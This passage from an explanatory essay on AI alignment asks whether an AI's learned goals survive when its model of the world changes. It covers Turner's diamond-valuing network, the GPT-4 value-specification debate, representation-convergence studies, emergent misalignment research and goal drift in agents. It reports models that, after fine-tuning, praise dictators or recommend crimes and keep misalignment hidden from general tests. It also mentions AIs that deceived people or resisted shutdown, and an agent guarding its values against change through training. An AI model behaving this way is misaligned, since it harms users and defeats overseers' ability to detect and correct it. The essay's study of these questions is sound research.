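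Sceptics answer that a network has no formula to break and, unlike de Blanc's temperature agent, always produces some output. Its concepts and tendencies also come from the same training, which can adjust them together, much as the commenter on the Arbital page argued. And language models learn human concepts early. Carlsmith's *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* contrasts this with evolution, which couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. An AI already has concepts such as honesty when developers start to shape its behaviour, so its motives are more likely to involve those concepts.

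The absence of a formula is only partly reassuring, because it can make failures harder to detect. A designer can see when a failed formula is missing an input, but a network whose concept has shifted may behave normally until it encounters a case where the old and new concepts differ.

### Turner's diamond-valuing network

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner described how ordinary training might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamonds, without anyone defining "diamond". His imagined procedure has five main steps.

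1. Train a network on pictures, text and human demonstrations, so that it learns a concept of diamond along with many others.
2. Let it control a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. Penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, so that the diamond concept is the best guide to reward.
3. Set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end of each.
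4. Offer it gambles, and reward it for preferring a half chance of five diamonds, worth 2.5 on average, to a certain two.
5. Once it understands its own training, it should protect its interest in diamonds, because it can predict that a version of itself without that interest would make fewer.

Turner uses the term "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that is active in some situations. He expects the network to have several, including shards for winning games and gaining power. The diamond shard would steer the network towards typical diamonds. Carbon-14 would matter much less than it did for Arbital's agent, because an AI that only wants plenty of diamonds can make ordinary ones.

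The network would keep learning about the world during training, and a more advanced concept might displace its original concept of a diamond. Turner thinks the rewards would prevent this. Each time the network uses its original concept to find a diamond, training strengthens the decisions that relied on that concept, so a rival concept would get little reinforcement.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected, and Turner answered him in the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. Soares first argued that training centred on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot. He said that tasks demanding real thought would also reward understanding the world or using memory efficiently, for example, and that these could become goals in themselves. Turner replied that his mazes and chess games do demand thought, and he accepted that the network would acquire other goals.

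Soares also expected the network to value things associated with diamonds, such as glitter, a stylized cut or being close to a diamond. Turner asked why it would not value diamonds as well. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and thought this was one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail, but that fairly simple measures could plausibly prevent it. Another critic worried, as ARC had, that a network would learn people's labelling mistakes. Turner had in mind only 50 to 1,000 labelled approaches and thought a few errors would do little harm.

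Soares and Turner disagreed mainly about what happens when an agent reflects on its values. Soares noted that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this conflict might decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones, and the strength of the original feelings doesn't settle which. A network with many shards would have many such conflicts. Turner answered that if an agent makes most of its decisions according to how many diamonds will result, it won't choose values that lead to fewer diamonds. One reader thought the shards most closely tied to planning, such as curiosity or a drive for power, would have an advantage, and that the rest might come to seem like a craving for ice cream, which people plan around but don't endorse.

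Other readers argued about a human parallel. One asked whether people stop having children as they become more capable, given that evolution gave them a jumble of desires rather than a single wish to reproduce. Another replied that birth rates fall with education and income, and that contraception has separated sex from reproduction. The first reader answered that most people in rich countries still have children, whereas MIRI expects an AI to end up not caring about humans at all. The parallel supports both sides to some extent, since the old desires have survived but no longer reliably lead to reproduction.

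Turner's argument about self-protection works best when the agent can foresee a change of values while its concept of diamond still applies, because it uses that concept to compare how many diamonds each of its possible future selves would make. In an ontological crisis, the concept no longer fits. Turner listed this as an open question. His example is an AI that thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it runs on many computers in a server farm. Its desire to be near diamonds might no longer activate in the right situations, because it is unclear what "near" means for such a system.

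Soares added that building an AI that makes some diamonds would not solve the original problem of specifying a diamond maximizer. Turner said he wasn't trying to solve that problem and considered it a poor choice of problem. He compared his proposal to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which works even though nobody knows in advance how the trained network will recognize a cat.

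### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

The debate soon turned to GPT-4. Yudkowsky had once imagined a machine that, when a man wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, throws her out of it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) observed that GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what people mean. He concluded that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues should consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before.

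Barnett's claim was about a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. MIRI researchers had described this function as hard to obtain, and in 2016 Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett thought people could now get judgments almost as good as an average person's by asking GPT-4. An AI might understand values but lie about them or stay silent, so understanding alone doesn't supply the function. Barnett did not claim that MIRI researchers had expected AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about those values.

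Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments well. He said the hard part was getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't address the main obstacle. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was mostly rebutting a claim he had not made.

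A reader then restated Barnett's point in terms of length, arguing that "ask GPT what is good" is a very short instruction for a program, so the complexity of human values no longer makes them a small target. A critic responded that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others thought this comparison unfair because a language model built into an AI, unlike a stranger on the telephone, could share the AI's information and keep up with its reasoning.

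Another reply was that a better world model makes every goal easier to specify, including unwanted ones. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training produces it. If the intended goal takes 40 bits and an unwanted goal that fits the training equally well takes 30, the unwanted one is about 1,000 times (2¹⁰) as likely. If a better world model shortens the descriptions to 15 and 5 bits, the difference is still 10 bits, so the ratio is the same. GPT-4's grasp of values therefore helps only if it makes the intended goal simpler relative to unwanted ones.

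Soares thought that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person was easy compared with singling out concepts that remain good when a powerful AI optimizes for them. When Barnett asked him to predict what models would fail to do, Soares suggested training a model only on data up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to propose that they pursue what people would want after further reflection, though he considered this only loosely connected to the ability he had in mind.

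Carlsmith questions how often such precision is necessary. He accepts that an AI that optimizes the long-term future very hard needs almost exactly the right values. But he would rather build AIs that follow instructions and won't resist shutdown or seize power, and these could have fairly strange motives as long as they behave safely in the situations they meet. Image classifiers make errors that no person would make, but people still find them reliable enough to use. If safe behavior is enough, a concept has to meet a lower standard after the AI's world model changes. The AI must still recognize an instruction or an attempt to shut it down in its new model, though, and Carlsmith agrees that strange motives make its behavior in unfamiliar cases harder to predict.

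Barnett's evidence weakens one older view, in which a machine rigidly follows a badly written formula. Restating his argument a year later, he emphasized that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. Like the example of the robot that can pass the butter, this is evidence only about familiar concepts. Turner also asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. Its behaviour alone may not answer that question.

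### Do networks arrive at the same concepts?

If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds for neural networks, a goal is more likely to survive a change of world model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

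One of their measures compares neighbours. Suppose one network processes 1,001 pictures and another processes their captions. For each item, researchers list the ten other items that each network represents most similarly to it. If the two networks' lists share four items on average, the score is 0.4. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,000 = 0.01 by chance. Other measures compare the numerical similarities among all the items at once.

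Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates many of these scores. A wider network represents each item with more numbers, which raises the scores that global measures give by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

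To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of the items many times and recalculated the best score each time. This gives a threshold c that unrelated networks would rarely exceed. A raw score T then becomes (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c. For example, a raw score of 0.4 becomes 0.33 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if it is 0.25. After this correction, most of the convergence in the global measures disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

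*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) objected that this comparison mixed up two differences, because the local measure depended only on which items were related, while the global ones also depended on distances. The paper introduced a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each network, it links all the items into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that the two trees share. On this measure larger networks did converge, even after the correction, and agreement weakened only when the distances also had to match.

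The distance requirement was very strict at some settings. Under the paper's formula, a link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other counts for 0.91 at the most tolerant of three settings, but for less than 0.0001 at the middle one. Networks could therefore have broadly similar distances and still score low. The advantage of larger networks also shrank as the requirement became stricter, which is stronger evidence against convergence in distances than the low scores are.

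These studies compare concepts and don't measure goals. They give some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but agreement about neighbours may not be enough to translate a goal from one network to another. Two networks might both have lonsdaleite as diamond's nearest neighbour, but much closer in the first network than in the second. An agent that values anything sufficiently similar to a typical diamond would then value lonsdaleite in the first network but not in the second. The studies also compare separate networks on the same items rather than following one network through a discovery. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes the convergence to shared factors such as training data, so the convergence may not extend to an AI that learns from experiments no person has done.

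### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, lets researchers compare one network before and after a change. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2025 to write insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, which indicates that the code's apparent purpose mattered as well as its content.

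This effect, known as emergent misalignment, is a change in behaviour. To see what had changed inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare its features before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that correspond to misaligned characters. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly and could be used to predict which models would show it.

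Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made a similar comparison in four openly available models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in well-behaved models to as much as 62%, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

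They then searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between what a model can predict and what it tends to do, since learning to predict stories about villains did not reliably make a model behave like a villain.

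The persona directions seem to exist before fine-tuning. The work on a pre-existing subspace found that, in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment from four unrelated kinds of training data relied on the same small set of directions in the original model. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding them to the original model produced it. If this is right, the model's concepts stay much the same and training changes which of them guide its answers. This changes the model's disposition, and perhaps its goals if the persona has any, but it is not an ontological crisis.

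*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. This would be closer to a change of concepts. If a model had learned to act as a helpful assistant but could no longer distinguish that character from others, it would have lost part of what its training referred to. But the damage would come from training on harmful data, whereas in de Blanc's case the new world model is better than the old one.

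It is also unclear how completely developers can undo the change. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests. Prompts that resembled the original training data still brought it out. General tests can therefore miss a disposition that remains in the network.

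### Following a goal through a change of model

A direct test would change what a system believes the world contains and then check whether it still pursues the same thing. No published experiment seems to do both.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) covers the second half. The researchers gave language models a goal, such as minimizing the emissions of an investment portfolio, and exposed them to a competing goal, such as maximizing profit. Some runs lasted more than 140,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the end, the researchers asked each model for its goal and had another model classify the answer. In one setting, stated goals moved further from the original as what the researchers call the instrumental phase grew longer, and nearly all the models that had drifted described a mixture of the two goals. The models' answers generally matched their behavior.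 This is evidence that a goal can change, at least in what models say and do, but the meanings of "emissions" and "profit" stayed the same throughout.

*Knowingly Wrong* reports that training language models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned. This differs from an ontological crisis, in which the beliefs change first and the goal then has to be adapted to them.

Accidents are weaker evidence still, because an AI can do something harmful for many reasons. Carlsmith noted that AIs that had deceived people or resisted shutdown had mostly done so for goals people could recognize, such as finishing a task. To count such an incident as an ontological crisis, investigators would have to find that a change in one of the AI's concepts had changed its goal.

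Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents to give it a new belief, may make the missing experiment possible. Other groups have begun to measure how deeply such beliefs take hold. One could train a model to protect a fictional kind of tree, then fine-tune it on documents reporting that the trees belong to two unrelated species. One could also train a second copy on equally surprising documents that leave the concept of the tree unchanged. If only the first copy began to neglect some of the trees, and its internal features for the tree had also split, the change of concept would be the most likely cause. Because the experimenters would have invented both the old concept and the new one, the result might not extend to a discovery that no person had foreseen.
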